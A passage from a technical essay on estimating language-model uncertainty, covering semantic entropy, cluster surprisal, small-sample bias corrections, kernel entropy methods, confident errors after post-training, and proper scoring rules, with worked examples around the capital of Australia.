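A model first learns to predict ordinary text. Developers then post-train it to follow instructions and give answers that people or automatic graders prefer. The first stage rewards probabilities that match how often each continuation occurs. Rewarding preferred answers works differently: if "Canberra" earns a reward and "Sydney" doesn't, the model earns most by always writing "Canberra", and its old 0.6 moves towards 1. If the grader wrongly prefers "Sydney", that moves towards 1 instead. Post-training can thus damage calibration, the match between a model's probabilities and how often it is right. (Reinforcement learning also changes token entropy directly, which matters when entropy is itself the training signal.)

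Minut and colleagues say that instruction tuning can weaken confidence scores based on logits, but their results for two models don't establish a general effect on detection. With instruction tuning, the AUROC of the raw logit fell from 0.569 to 0.546 for Llama 3, the example they cite, and rose from 0.495 to 0.634 for Mistral.

AUROC also can't show whether the scores are calibrated, because it depends only on their order. If post-training halved every token entropy, the AUROC of mean token entropy would stay the same, but a warning threshold chosen for the old model would miss many of the errors it used to catch. Anyone using these scores to flag answers should therefore choose a new threshold whenever the provider updates the model, using answers already marked as correct or incorrect.

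## Entropy over the meanings of sampled answers

Token probabilities mix a model's uncertainty about facts with its uncertainty about wording. Semantic entropy removes the uncertainty about wording by treating all answers with the same meaning as one outcome. Lorenz Kuhn, Yarin Gal and Sebastian Farquhar introduced it in 2023, and Farquhar and colleagues tested it on a larger scale in 2024.

### How to compute it

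1. Ask the model the same question M times, changing only the random seed.
2. Sort the answers into groups by meaning. One answer entails another if the second must be true whenever the first is. Two answers belong in the same group if each entails the other.
3. Estimate the probability of each group from the answers in it.
4. Take the entropy of the group probabilities.

For the second step, a program compares each answer in turn with the first member of every existing group. An answer that matches none starts a new group. The comparison must include the question, because "Paris" entails "The capital of France is Paris" only as an answer to a question about the capital of France. The program uses another language model to check whether one answer entails the other. Farquhar and colleagues tried DeBERTa, a small model trained to recognise entailment, and chose GPT-3.5 for sentence-length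 answers because its results agreed well with human raters' judgements.

The third step has two versions. The first weights each answer by its probability:

P(Cᵢ | x) ≈ (sum of p(s | x) over the answers in group i) / (sum of p(s | x) over all M answers)

Here p(s | x) is the probability of the answer after correcting for its length, which means raising it to the power 1/m for an answer of m tokens. The second version ignores the probabilities and counts answers:

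P(Cᵢ | x) ≈ (number of answers in group i) / M

Semantic entropy is then the same in both versions:

SE(x) = −Σᵢ P(Cᵢ | x) log P(Cᵢ | x)

In the Australian example, six answers meant Canberra, three meant Sydney and one meant Melbourne. The counting version gives probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and an entropy of 0.90 nats. For the weighted version, suppose all ten answers have different wording, and the length-corrected probability is 0.5 for each Canberra answer, 0.4 for each Sydney answer and 0.3 for the Melbourne answer. The group totals are then 3.0, 1.2 and 0.3. These add up to 4.5 rather than 1, so the formula divides each by 4.5, which gives group probabilities of 0.67, 0.27 and 0.07 and an entropy of 0.80 nats.

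The weighted version uses more information, but Farquhar and colleagues found that counting worked about as well. They acknowledge that the length correction has little theoretical justification. In *Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification*, McCabe, Melamed and colleagues (2025) also found that the two versions give similar values on average. Counting needs only the text of the answers, so it works with services that don't provide probabilities.

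If all ten answers differ in wording, the entropy over exact strings is ln 10, or 2.303 nats, whatever the answers mean. Shannon's rule for successive choices splits this into 0.898 nats for the choice of city and 1.405 nats, about 61% of the total, for the choice of wording.

### Scoring the question or the answer

Semantic entropy has one value for each question. The cluster surprisal of an answer is −log P(Cᵢ | x), where Cᵢ is the group the answer belongs to, so cluster surprisal can differ between answers to the same question.

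| Meaning of the answer | Answers | Cluster surprisal (nats) | Semantic entropy (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canberra | 6 | 0.51 | 0.90 |
| Sydney | 3 | 1.20 | 0.90 |
| Melbourne | 1 | 2.30 | 0.90 |

Semantic entropy is the average of the cluster surprisals, weighted by the number of answers in each cluster. Only cluster surprisal meets the first requirement for an entropic cost, that it apply to a single output. Choosing the answer with the lowest cluster surprisal amounts to taking a majority vote.

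Researchers use semantic entropy to score individual answers, although it measures variation across a set of sampled answers. Farquhar and colleagues computed it from ten samples and used it to predict whether an eleventh answer, drawn at low temperature, was correct. This works to the extent that models make more mistakes on questions where their answers vary in meaning.

The difference between scoring a question and scoring an answer matters when someone adapts the method to check a particular claim. *Reliability Scales Inversely* (2026) draws 25 more responses to the same prompt and groups them by whether they entail the claim, contradict it or do neither. The score is the entropy over these three groups. In the Australia example, the claim that Canberra is the capital would score 0.67, because six answers support it and four contradict it. The claim that Melbourne is the capital would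 score 0.33, because one answer supports it and nine contradict it. The Melbourne claim would look safer because almost all the answers reject it. Cluster surprisal avoids this problem because it depends only on the share of answers that agree with the claim.

Neither measure involves the truth, so confident errors are out of reach for both.

### The Oxford results of 2024

Farquhar and colleagues tested six open models from the Llama 2, Falcon and Mistral families, with 7 to 70 billion parameters. They used five sets of questions, covering trivia, general knowledge, life sciences, real Google searches and elementary maths, with 400 test questions per set. This made 30 combinations of model and question set.

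The average AUROC of semantic entropy was 0.790. Naive entropy, which uses the probabilities of the exact token sequences without grouping them, scored 0.691. A method that shows the model its own sampled answers and asks whether the best one is true scored 0.698. A classifier trained on the model's activations scored 0.687. Semantic entropy averaged between 0.78 and 0.81 for every model family and size.

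These figures count every wrong answer, including confident errors that semantic entropy can't detect. The classifier could in principle detect those too, yet it scored lower than semantic entropy, and Farquhar and colleagues conclude from this that confabulations are a main kind of error. I would not put much weight on this inference, because the classifier was simple and trained on a few hundred examples, which may explain its lower score.

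The team also withheld the reference passages that come with some of the datasets, partly to induce confabulations, so confabulations may make up a smaller share of errors in ordinary use.

Longer texts need extra steps, because two paragraphs may agree on some claims and not on others. Farquhar and colleagues had GPT-4 write short biographies of 21 people and split them into 150 claims, of which 45 were false. For each claim, a language model wrote six questions that the claim might answer. The questions kept the new samples on the same topic as the claim, whereas a resampled sentence may describe a person's family where the original described their job. GPT-4 answered each question three times, and the team computed the semantic entropy of those three answers together with the original claim. The claim's score was the average over the six questions.

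This score had a higher AUROC than asking GPT-4 directly whether the claim was likely to be true. It also beat a method that first showed GPT-4 the sampled answers, although that method was slightly more accurate than the score once the system could reject the most suspicious 20% of claims. The test was small and covered one model. Most of the mistakes came from the question-writing step, which sometimes produced questions that missed the point of a claim.

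### Evaluations since 2025

Later results vary much more. In *Entropy Alone is Insufficient for Safe Selective Prediction in LLMs* (2026), semantic entropy had AUROCs across four models of 0.75 to 0.88 on TriviaQA, 0.72 to 0.81 on the biomedical questions of BioASQ, and 0.65 to 0.77 on a harder set of medical questions. For Llama 3.2 3B, semantic entropy clearly beat the surprisal of the answer on TriviaQA (0.884 against 0.664), but the two were about equal on the harder medical questions (0.688 against 0.690).

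Li, Fang and colleagues (2026) got much worse results in *OpenHalDet*, which compared 16 detectors on 17 datasets. On question answering, semantic entropy averaged between 0.59 and 0.66, depending on the model. Perplexity, which needs only one answer, averaged between 0.67 and 0.76 and scored higher on all four models. On summaries, semantic entropy was barely better than guessing, at 0.52 to 0.56.

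The two studies even disagree about the same model and dataset. For Llama 3.2 3B on TriviaQA, Li and colleagues measured 0.79 for semantic entropy and 0.83 for perplexity. Several of their choices may have put semantic entropy at a disadvantage:

- They drew five samples per question, where Farquhar and colleagues drew ten.
- They used a different entailment model, because DeBERTa didn't run on their system.
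- Two of the eight question-answering datasets are multiple choice, and the models answered with a letter. An entailment model has little to go on when it compares "B" with "C". Li and colleagues describe replacing the letters with the full answers for another detector, but not for semantic entropy.
- They weighted samples by the probability of the whole sequence, apparently without correcting for length. On a long answer, a gap of 5 nats between two samples would give one about 150 times the weight of the other. The entropy would then be close to zero even if every sample meant something different.

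The benchmark chooses the direction of each score after the results are known, which helped the method. Even a detector that rates wrong answers as safer than correct ones can therefore score above 0.5.

Two smaller evaluations also found weak results. *BEACON* (2026) reports 0.595 for semantic entropy alone and up to 0.825 for its own method, which combines semantic entropy with 30 other features. The developers of the competing method made this comparison themselves. *HalluScan* (Cherif, 2026) tested 600 responses from models with 1.5 to 3 billion parameters. Its SemE detector, apparently semantic entropy, gave higher risk scores to correct answers than to wrong ones. The hallucination rate differed 37-fold across the three subject areas, so the reversal could come partly from pooling areas where answers vary for different reasons.

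These results suggest that semantic entropy can work well on short factual questions, but that the 0.790 reported in 2024 is a poor guide to its performance elsewhere. Its advantage over simple token scores depends on how the answers are sampled and grouped. Li and colleagues also tested Llama 3.3 70B on some of the datasets, and perplexity again did better than semantic entropy on TriviaQA (0.79 against 0.70). They tested no commercial models.

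### What ten samples miss

Entropy estimated from a small sample is too low on average. Suppose a model gives two answers with probability 0.5 each, so the true entropy is 0.693 nats. Two samples match half the time, which gives an estimate of 0, and differ half the time, which gives 0.693. The average estimate is 0.347, half the true value. *Measuring Grammatical Diversity from Small Corpora* (2024) notes that researchers have known about this bias since at least the 1950s.

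The standard correction adds (k − 1) / (2M), where k is the number of groups and M is the number of sampled answers. With three groups and ten answers, this is 2/20, or 0.10 nats, which raises the estimate for the Australian question from 0.90 to 1.00. The correction is usually too small, because k should be the number of meanings the model could produce, and some may not appear in the sample.

McCabe and colleagues compare this to a problem in ecology, where a researcher who has caught ten animals wants to know how many species are still unseen. The Good–Turing method estimates how much of the total probability the observed groups cover:

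coverage = 1 − f₁ / M

where f₁ is the number of groups with exactly one member. Melbourne is the only such group here, so the estimated coverage is 0.9 and the estimated number of meanings is 3 / 0.9, or about 3.3. The Chao–Shen estimator uses the coverage to correct the entropy. It shrinks each group's share by the coverage, then gives more weight to small groups, since others like them have probably gone unseen. For the Australian question it gives 1.06 nats.

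The method fails when every answer has a different meaning, because the estimated coverage is then zero. McCabe and colleagues therefore combined it with an estimate based on how strongly the answers entail one another. They compared estimates from ten samples with the weighted semantic entropy of 100 samples, which they treated as the true value. On BioASQ, their correction cut the mean squared error by more than half for all five models they tested.

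A more accurate estimate of entropy may not be much better at detecting wrong answers. A bias that was equal for all questions would leave the AUROC unchanged. But the bias is larger for questions whose answers have many possible meanings, which compresses the differences between questions. McCabe and colleagues found that corrected entropy detected wrong answers better than uncorrected entropy. Two estimates of the number of meanings did better still, which suggests that the sizes of the groups add little. *Mind the Unseen Mass* (2026) combines similar methods and finds that the gains are largest with the fewest samples.

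No correction can identify which meanings are missing from the sample. A meaning with probability 0.1 fails to appear in ten samples 35% of the time, and one with probability 0.05 fails to appear 60% of the time. Even when all ten answers have the same meaning, the model could still give answers with other meanings about a quarter of the time.

The sampling rules may exclude some meanings. Farquhar and colleagues drew each token from the smallest set of likely tokens that held 90% of the probability. If the model's next-token probabilities are 0.6 for Canberra, 0.3 for Sydney and 0.1 for Melbourne, the first two already make up 90%, so Melbourne would never appear. The entropy would be 0.64 nats however many samples one drew.

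Meanings missing from the samples are a bigger problem for cluster surprisal. If none of the ten samples has the same meaning as an answer, the answer's estimated probability is zero and its surprisal is infinite. Counting the answer itself as an eleventh sample limits the surprisal to ln 11, or 2.40 nats. But an answer with a true probability of one in a thousand would then often get the same score as one with a probability of one in twenty.

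### Mistakes in grouping

Errors by the entailment model can raise or lower the estimate. If it classifies one of the six Canberra answers as different in meaning from the others, the groups become 5, 3, 1 and 1, and the entropy rises from 0.90 to 1.17 nats. This mistake has more than twice the effect of the standard correction for small samples. The cluster surprisal of the misplaced answer rises from 0.51 to 2.30, the same as Melbourne's, even though it gives the correct majority answer. If the model wrongly merges Sydney with Melbourne, the entropy falls to 0.67.

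The grouping can be unhelpful even when the model judges entailment correctly. Farquhar and colleagues describe a question about when the broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service. Some answers were "1 October 1998" and others "1998". The full date entails the year but not vice versa, so the answers went into separate groups. Semantic entropy flagged a confabulation, although all the answers were right.

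In the biography test, the team used a looser rule, under which two answers match if at least one entails the other and neither contradicts the other. This rule would group the date with the year, but the groups can then depend on the order of the answers. If "1998" comes first, "1 October 1998" and "1 November 1998" both match it, so all three form one group with an entropy of zero. If "1 October 1998" comes first, "1998" joins it and "1 November 1998" starts a new group.

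Long solutions to maths problems are especially hard to group. Muhammed, Tuccari and colleagues (2026), in *SelfCheck-Eval*, point out that the maths problems in the Oxford study were at primary-school level. In harder problems, two solutions can share most of their steps and reach different answers, or share almost none and reach the same one. Grouping solutions by their final number alone would avoid this difficulty, but it would hide errors in the reasoning. Muhammed and colleagues checked 998 GPT-4o solutions to competition problems and found that 137 were right throughout and another 38 had the right final answer but small errors in the steps.

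### Replacing groups with degrees of similarity

Kernel methods score how similar in meaning each pair of answers is, from 0 to 1, instead of deciding whether the two mean exactly the same thing. The scores go in a table with one row and one column per answer. The methods divide the table by the number of answers, compute its eigenvalues, and use these in the entropy formula in place of the groups' shares. For the ten answers about Australia, with a similarity of 1 within each group and 0 between groups, the eigenvalues are 0.6, 0.3, 0.1 and seven zeros. Their entropy is 0.90 nats, the same as the semantic entropy.

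The results differ when answers are partly similar. For the two answers "1 October 1998" and "1998", putting the answers in separate groups gives an entropy of 0.69, and putting them in a single group gives 0. With a similarity of 0.6, the eigenvalues are 0.8 and 0.2 and the entropy is 0.50. Kernel Language Entropy, which Nikitin and colleagues proposed in 2024, is a method of this kind. In McCabe and colleagues' comparison, it and the two estimates of the number of meanings were the three best detectors.

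Li and Du (2026), in *Soft-Community Kernel Rényi Spectrum for Semantic Uncertainty Estimation in Large Language Models*, developed a more elaborate version:

1. They measure the similarity of two answers in two ways. One compares their embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent the meaning of a sentence. The other uses entailment scores in both directions. The overall similarity is the square root of the product, so a pair with 0.9 on one measure and 0.4 on the other gets 0.6.
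2. They use these similarities to give each answer a degree of membership in several overlapping groups. An answer might belong 70% to one group and 30% to another.
3. They represent each group by a weighted sum of its members' embeddings, and combine the groups into a single table, the kernel.
4. They compute the Rényi entropy of the kernel's eigenvalues.

Rényi entropy is a family of measures with an adjustable setting α:

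H_α = log(Σ λᵢ^α) / (1 − α)

where the λᵢ are the eigenvalues, scaled to add up to 1. A low α gives more influence to rare meanings, and a high α gives more to common ones. With eigenvalues of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, the result is 1.10 at α = 0, which is simply the logarithm of the number of groups. It approaches the ordinary entropy of 0.90 as α approaches 1, and falls to 0.78 at α = 2.

Li and Du report that their estimates are more stable than semantic entropy and better at separating right answers from wrong ones, particularly with few samples. However, the method has more settings to choose, and its results are harder to interpret. Li and Du note that embeddings can rate contradictory sentences as similar, so they add entailment scores in the first step. The third step may bring the problem back, because it builds the kernel from embeddings alone. If the embeddings of "The capital is Canberra"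 and "The capital is Sydney" are nearly the same, the kernel could have one dominant eigenvalue and the entropy could be low even though the answers disagree.

### The cost of sampling

All of these methods need several answers to each question. Li and colleagues timed their detectors on Llama 3.2 3B with a single GPU. Semantic entropy with five samples took 444 seconds per 100 questions, while perplexity took 4.5 seconds. Nearly all the difference came from generating the extra answers, since grouping and scoring them took about 7 seconds. Generating the samples in parallel would shorten the wait, but the model would still generate the same number of tokens.

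Grouping takes more compute when a large language model judges entailment. Ten answers with ten different meanings make 45 pairs, and checking each pair in both directions takes 90 calls to the model. If all ten answers mean the same thing, grouping them takes only 18 calls.

Checking long texts takes far more computation. In the biography test, each claim needed six questions with three new answers each. The 150 claims required 2,700 new answers, or about 130 for each biography, and the biographies averaged only 442 characters. The method in *Reliability Scales Inversely* takes less computation because it can use the same 25 responses to check every claim in a text, though it has the problem with widely contradicted claims described above. Training a probe to predict semantic entropy from the model's activations on a single answer can also save time.

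### Ambiguity and ignorance

High semantic entropy doesn't always mean the model lacks knowledge. If asked to name an Australian city, a model might give ten different Australian cities in ten samples. Every answer would be right, but the semantic entropy would be 2.30 nats, the highest possible value for ten samples. Cluster surprisal has the same problem, because each city would also have a surprisal of 2.30 nats. McCabe and colleagues included a set of 131 questions of this kind, some with hundreds of acceptable answers. They describe semantic entropy and similar measures as indicators of diversity rather than of factual error.

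Researchers call uncertainty that comes from the question itself aleatoric, and uncertainty that comes from a lack of knowledge epistemic. Farquhar and colleagues don't separate the two, but they mention mutual information as a possible alternative to entropy. Mutual information measures how much one outcome reveals about another:

I(A; B) = Σ P(a, b) log [P(a, b) / (P(a) P(b))]

Mutual information is zero when two outcomes are independent. Answers sampled in separate runs are always independent, so measuring it between them directly would be no use. In 2024, Yadkori and colleagues proposed asking the question again with the model's first answer included in the prompt as a possible answer. If the model has learned several right answers, seeing one of them should not change its response much. If it hasn't learned the answer, it may treat the one in the prompt as evidence and repeat it.

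Mutual information between successive answers can distinguish cases that have the same semantic entropy. Suppose a model asked for an Australian city says Sydney or Melbourne with probability 0.5 each, and these probabilities stay the same when either city is added to the prompt. The entropy is 0.693 nats and the mutual information is zero. If the model is asked for the birth year of an obscure person, it might say 1921 or 1934, again with probability 0.5 each, but repeat whichever year is added to the prompt 90% of the time. The entropy is still 0.693 nats, but the mutual information is 0.9 × ln 1.8 + 0.1 × ln 0.2 = 0.368 nats.

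This depends on how the model responds to the added answer. If it treats the prompt as a request for a different city, it might say Melbourne 90% of the time after seeing Sydney, and Sydney 90% of the time after seeing Melbourne. The mutual information would again be 0.368, even though the model has learned both answers. The method would also wrongly rate a model as lacking knowledge on questions with several right answers if the model tends to copy answers from the prompt. It needs another round of sampling for each first answer, so it takes more compute than semantic entropy.

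## Confident errors and costs measured against the truth

Token scores and semantic entropy both come from the model's own probabilities. There is a simple objection to using any such number as a cost for falsehood:

1. The model's weights and the prompt fix its probabilities.
2. A cost computed only from those probabilities therefore stays the same if the facts change and the model doesn't.
3. Whether an answer is true does depend on the facts.
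4. The same cost can therefore go with a true answer or a false one, and no threshold on it can guarantee to separate a confident truth from a confident error.

If Australia moved its capital to Sydney, the imaginary model would still give the same ten answers. Their semantic entropy would still be 0.90 nats and the cluster surprisal of Canberra 0.51 nats, but Canberra, the majority answer, would now be false. A more elaborate formula computed only from the model would not detect the change either.

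Facts influence a model through its training text. If Sydney had always been the capital of Australia, most of the text would have said so, and the model would probably answer "Sydney". A model's probabilities therefore carry some information about the world, but only what the text contained, including its mistakes.

### When entropy can still predict errors

The objection rules out a guarantee, but entropy could still predict errors on average. If a model makes most of its mistakes on questions where its answers vary, wrong answers will tend to have higher entropy than right ones. Entropy predicts errors best when the model is well calibrated, and checking calibration requires questions with known answers.

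A rough calculation shows how much confident errors can lower a detector's AUROC. Suppose the detector does no better than chance at telling confident errors from right answers, but scores all other errors above every right answer. If a share c of the errors are confident, its AUROC is (1 − c) × 1 + c × 0.5, or 1 − c/2. That is 0.95 if 10% of the errors are confident and 0.70 if 60% are.

### How common confident errors are

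*Trust Me, I'm Wrong* (Simhi, Itzhak and colleagues, 2025) used much the same approach as the later *HACK* study. It reframed trivia questions that a model had answered correctly, for example as coming from a child who wanted help with a school project. The threshold for counting an answer as "certain" was the one that best separated the resulting wrong answers from the right ones. Between 10% and 40% of the wrong answers counted as certain, whether certainty was measured by token probability or semantic entropy.

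When two sets of scores overlap, some errors will always fall on the wrong side of a threshold, so these percentages could partly reflect noise. However, the same questions tended to produce confident errors in different frames. For Llama 3.1 8B on TriviaQA, the confident errors in two frames overlapped by 27%, compared with 4% for same-sized random sets of wrong answers. The study excludes learned falsehoods, so its results don't measure how common confident errors are overall.

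Wang (2026), in *Confidently Wrong*, counted confident errors of every kind on FinQA, a set of about 6,100 questions that require calculations from company filings. Each model gave one main answer and eight more at temperature 0.7. Wang called the main answer confident if all eight agreed with it. The published counts give these approximate rates:

| Model | Wrong when all eight agree | Wrong otherwise | Share of all errors that are confident |
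|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B | 23% | 65% | 62% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 15% | 54% | 13% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 20% | 64% | 44% |

Answers were about three times as likely to be wrong when the samples disagreed. But in most of Qwen's errors, all eight samples agreed. Matching answers have zero entropy whether they are right or wrong, so an entropy threshold could catch at most 38% of Qwen's errors without also flagging every unanimous answer.

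Eight samples can miss less likely answers, so a model may have been uncertain even when all eight agreed. Wang estimates that 4% to 6% of the marks are wrong, so some answers counted as confident errors are probably correct.

High agreement among a model's samples can be a very poor guide to whether its answer is correct. Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, analysed 265,000 answers that 53 students collected from three OpenAI models, with 50 samples per question. Agreement correlated positively with correctness in all 12 comparisons, with rank correlations between 0.20 and 0.59. But on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, at least 80% of GPT-4.1's samples agreed in 77% of cases, and the majority answer was wrong in 48% of those. It was wrong in 52% of cases overall, so the error rate was only four points lower when agreement was high. The students wrote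 their own prompts and didn't record the exact model versions, but a small rerun with a fixed prompt and known versions gave a similar pattern.

### The effects of post-training and reasoning

Post-training seems to make confident errors more common. In *The Alignment Paradox*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) compared five base models of 7 to 14 billion parameters with their instruction-tuned versions on 22,267 trivia questions. They measured confidence as the geometric mean of the token probabilities. Errors with a confidence of at least 0.95 made up 0.2% to 0.5% of all answers from the base models and 2.5% to 9.3% from the tuned versions.

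When their confidence in an answer was at least 0.95, the base models were wrong 3% to 4% of the time, about as often as that confidence implied, while the tuned models were wrong 11% to 26% of the time.

Part of this increase comes from the format of the prompt. When Huang and colleagues gave three tuned models the bare prompts they had used for the base models, the number of confident errors fell by 47% for Mistral, 59% for Qwen and 83% for Llama. They attribute most of the overconfidence to changes in the weights, but their counts for Qwen and Llama suggest that the chat format mattered more. Chat-style answers may contain more predictable words, which raise the average probability per token. Even with bare prompts, the tuned models made 4 to 14 times as many confident errors as the base models.

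Huang and colleagues also report that tuning reduced the AUROC of semantic entropy from 0.78 to 0.51, well below the 0.70 to 0.88 that other evaluations found on TriviaQA. They describe drawing repeated samples only for the high-confidence errors, so it is unclear which answers the 0.51 covers. If it covers only high-confidence answers, a score near chance is unsurprising.

*Hallucination as Commitment Failure* (2026) found that in 16% to 47% of hallucinations by instruction-tuned models, the correct answer still had substantial probability. A method that uses the whole probability distribution might detect some of these errors.

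Reasoning before answering reduces the number of errors but makes the remaining ones more alike. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, tested two Qwen3 models that can run with reasoning on or off using the same weights. The measure was the chance that two wrong answers to one question match:

C = Σₐ nₐ(nₐ − 1) / [n(n − 1)]

Here n is the number of wrong answers and nₐ is the number that give the wrong answer a. The wrong answers to the Australian question are three Sydneys and one Melbourne, so C = (3 × 2 + 1 × 0) / (4 × 3) = 0.5. Turning reasoning on raised C in all ten comparisons, for example from 0.38 to 0.51 for the 8B model on a set of maths problems. It also reduced the share of questions on which more than half the answers were wrong, from 37% to 14%. A reasoning model may therefore be more reliable overall even though disagreement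 among its answers reveals less about its remaining mistakes. In the 8B model, a higher token log-probability predicted a right answer with reasoning off but a wrong answer with reasoning on.

How well a detector performs depends heavily on which errors an evaluation counts. *Too Consistent to Detect* (2025) separated errors that the model repeated in all 15 samples from the rest. Althoubi gives its AUROCs for semantic entropy as 0.46 on the repeated errors and 0.88 on the others. Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026), in *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, re-evaluated 14 methods and found that the detectors flagged openly uncertain answers, such as "I'm not sure, but maybe Sydney", more readily than confident falsehoods. An evaluation that counts hedged answers as hallucinations thus gives detectors credit for doubts that any reader can see. (Kim and colleagues use "confabulation" for a confident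 answer that stays wrong under every rephrasing, which is nearly the opposite of how Farquhar and colleagues use it.)

There is less evidence about more capable commercial models. *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2026) tested models including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Their wrong answers usually came with lower stated confidence than their right ones, but the stated confidence in wrong answers was often still high. Stated confidence is what a model writes about its own certainty, so these results don't show how well the models' token probabilities or semantic entropy would distinguish wrong answers from right ones.

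### Why training on text produces errors

Kalai and colleagues offer an explanation of why base models are calibrated and why they make errors. They show that a model that generates only valid text could also solve a classification problem, so models must make errors in generation where the classification is hard.

Let V be the set of valid strings and E the set of plausible errors. The classification problem uses an equal mixture of valid strings from the training text and errors chosen at random, and the task is to say which is which. Any language model can serve as a classifier by accepting strings to which it gives a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of possible errors. If the training text contains no errors, then

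error rate ≥ 2 × (misclassification rate) − |V|/|E| − δ

The error rate is the probability that the model generates an error. The last term, δ, is the difference between the total probability the model gives to the accepted strings and those strings' share of the training text.

The classifier can make two kinds of mistake, and doubling the misclassification rate gives the sum of their rates:

- **Accepting an error.** Every accepted error has a probability above 1/|E|, so the fraction of errors that the classifier accepts is at most the probability that the model generates one of them.
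- **Rejecting a valid string.** The share of the training text that the classifier rejects is at most δ more than the probability that the model generates a rejected string. The rejected strings include errors, which count towards the model's error rate, and valid strings, whose total probability is at most |V|/|E|.

Adding the two gives the bound. A birthday question has two valid responses, the right date and "I don't know", and 364 wrong dates, so |V|/|E| is 0.005. If the classifier gets 20% of its cases wrong and δ is 0.01, the model must generate errors at least 38% of the time.

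Pretraining tends to make δ small because it minimises the average surprisal of the training text. If δ were not zero, the model could lower that surprisal by scaling the probabilities of all the accepted strings up or down. A system can avoid errors entirely if, for example, it answers a fixed list of questions from a database and otherwise outputs "I don't know", but its δ is then large because its output doesn't resemble the training text.

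A second bound covers facts that follow no pattern, such as birthdays. If a fraction s of the facts in the training text appear only once, the error rate of a base model is roughly at least s. The reasoning is the same as in the Good–Turing estimate of unseen meanings: many facts seen only once suggest that many others never appeared. The full bound, which holds with at least 99% probability, is

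error rate ≥ s − 2/|E| − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

where N is the number of training examples and |E| is now the smallest number of wrong answers to any question. If 20% of birthdays appear once and δ is zero, the guaranteed error rate is 18% with 100 million examples but only 8% with one million.

Entropy could detect many of these errors. If someone's birthday never appears in the training text, a calibrated model should spread its probability evenly over the 365 dates, which gives an entropy of 5.9 nats. Base models should therefore be uncertain when they make most of the errors that the theory predicts. But the theory assumes error-free training text, so it doesn't cover falsehoods that a model learns from its training data. A calibrated model may give those falsehoods high probability.

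Post-training can turn such guesses into confident errors. Kalai and colleagues found that nine of ten popular benchmarks gave no credit for "I don't know", so developers who optimise a model for these tests reward it for guessing. This is consistent with the loss of calibration that Huang and colleagues found in their experiments.

### What labelled falsehoods add

A model's probabilities aren't guaranteed to separate truth from error, but a detector could also learn from reliable text. Karbasi, Sous and colleagues (2025) ask in *(Im)possibility of Automated Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* whether an unlimited supply of true statements would be enough to train one.

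In this setting, a detector has a list of candidate worlds, each a set of statements that might be the true ones. It receives true statements one at a time, and every true statement turns up eventually. It can also check whether the model can produce any given statement. After each new true statement, it must output a verdict on whether the model ever produces falsehoods. It succeeds if its verdict is always right from some point on.

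Karbasi and colleagues prove that such a detector exists only when true statements alone are enough to identify the real world among the candidates. This problem, called language identification, dates from the 1960s and is unsolvable for most collections of candidates.

For example, suppose that the statements are numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on, and that the model can produce all of them. In one candidate world every statement is true, and in each of the others only the first n are true. After seeing statements 1 to 100, the detector can't tell whether statement 101 is false or just hasn't turned up yet. If it decides that the model produces no falsehoods, it may be wrong forever. If it changes its verdict whenever new statements stop appearing, a world where everything is true can keep it switching by pausing and resuming. (The paper's own illustration uses the multiples of each whole number,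 but there the problem is easy, because the smallest number seen so far eventually identifies the set.)

Labelled false examples remove the difficulty. The detector now receives every statement, true or false, with a label, and it classifies the model as hallucinating if the model can produce any statement labelled false. Any falsehood the model can produce will eventually appear among the labelled statements. In the example, statement 101 would arrive labelled false.

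The result concerns whether a model ever produces a falsehood. A detector can have a good AUROC on individual answers without settling that question, so the result doesn't limit how well detectors can do in practice. The positive half of the result doesn't establish how many labels the detector needs, and the detector can't determine when its verdict has become final.

### Log loss, Brier score and KL divergence

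With labels, one can define costs that depend on the truth. Log loss is the surprisal of the correct answer:

log loss = −log Q(correct answer)

where Q is the model's distribution over answers. Cluster surprisal uses the same formula for the answer the model gave, whether or not it is correct.

The Brier score adds up the squared differences between the model's probabilities and the truth:

Brier score = Σᵢ (qᵢ − yᵢ)²

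Here qᵢ is the probability of answer i, and yᵢ is 1 for the correct answer and 0 for the others. With probabilities of 0.6 for Canberra, 0.3 for Sydney and 0.1 for Melbourne, both costs depend on which city is the capital, while entropy does not:

| If the capital were | Semantic entropy (nats) | Log loss (nats) | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canberra | 0.90 | 0.51 | 0.26 |
| Sydney | 0.90 | 1.20 | 0.86 |
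| Melbourne | 0.90 | 2.30 | 1.26 |

Entropy and log loss differ most when a model is confidently wrong. If a model asked for the capital of Australia gives Sydney a probability of 0.99 and Canberra 0.01, its entropy is only 0.06 nats but its log loss is 4.61. Log loss has no upper limit, while the Brier score summed over all possible answers can't exceed 2.

A simpler Brier score takes the squared difference between the confidence in one answer and 1 if the answer is right or 0 if it is wrong. It ranges from 0 (best) to 1 (worst), and always reporting 50% scores 0.25. Ding computed this score on GPQA Diamond, using the share of agreeing samples as the confidence. GPT-4.1 scored 0.42, and all six combinations of model and prompt scored worse than always reporting 50% would have.

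KL divergence extends log loss to questions with more than one right answer. If P is the true distribution over answers, then

average log loss = H(P) + KL(P ‖ Q)

When a question has a single right answer, P gives that answer probability 1, so H(P) is zero and the KL divergence equals the log loss. When there are two equally good answers, H(P) is 0.693 nats. A model that gives each of them probability 0.4 and a wrong answer 0.2 has an average log loss of 0.916 nats. Subtracting H(P) leaves 0.223 nats for the KL divergence, which comes from the probability the model gives the wrong answer.

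Choosing P is the hard part. Pretraining already minimises log loss, but its P is the distribution of the training text. If 30% of the relevant text named Sydney as Australia's capital, a model would minimise its loss by giving Sydney a probability of 0.3. Log loss measures falsehood only if P comes from a source that someone has checked.

### Why honest confidence gets the best score

Log loss and the Brier score are proper scoring rules, so a forecaster gets the best expected score by reporting its real beliefs. Suppose an answer has probability p of being right and the model reports confidence q. The expected log loss is −p log q − (1 − p) log(1 − q), which is lowest at q = p. The expected Brier score is p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q², which is also lowest at q = p because its derivative with respect to q is 2(q − p).

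Some reasonable-looking penalties lack this property. One example is a linear penalty of 1 − q for a right answer and q for a wrong one. The table gives the expected penalties when p is 0.6, along with the entropy of the reported probabilities.

| Reported confidence | Log loss | Brier score | Linear penalty | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
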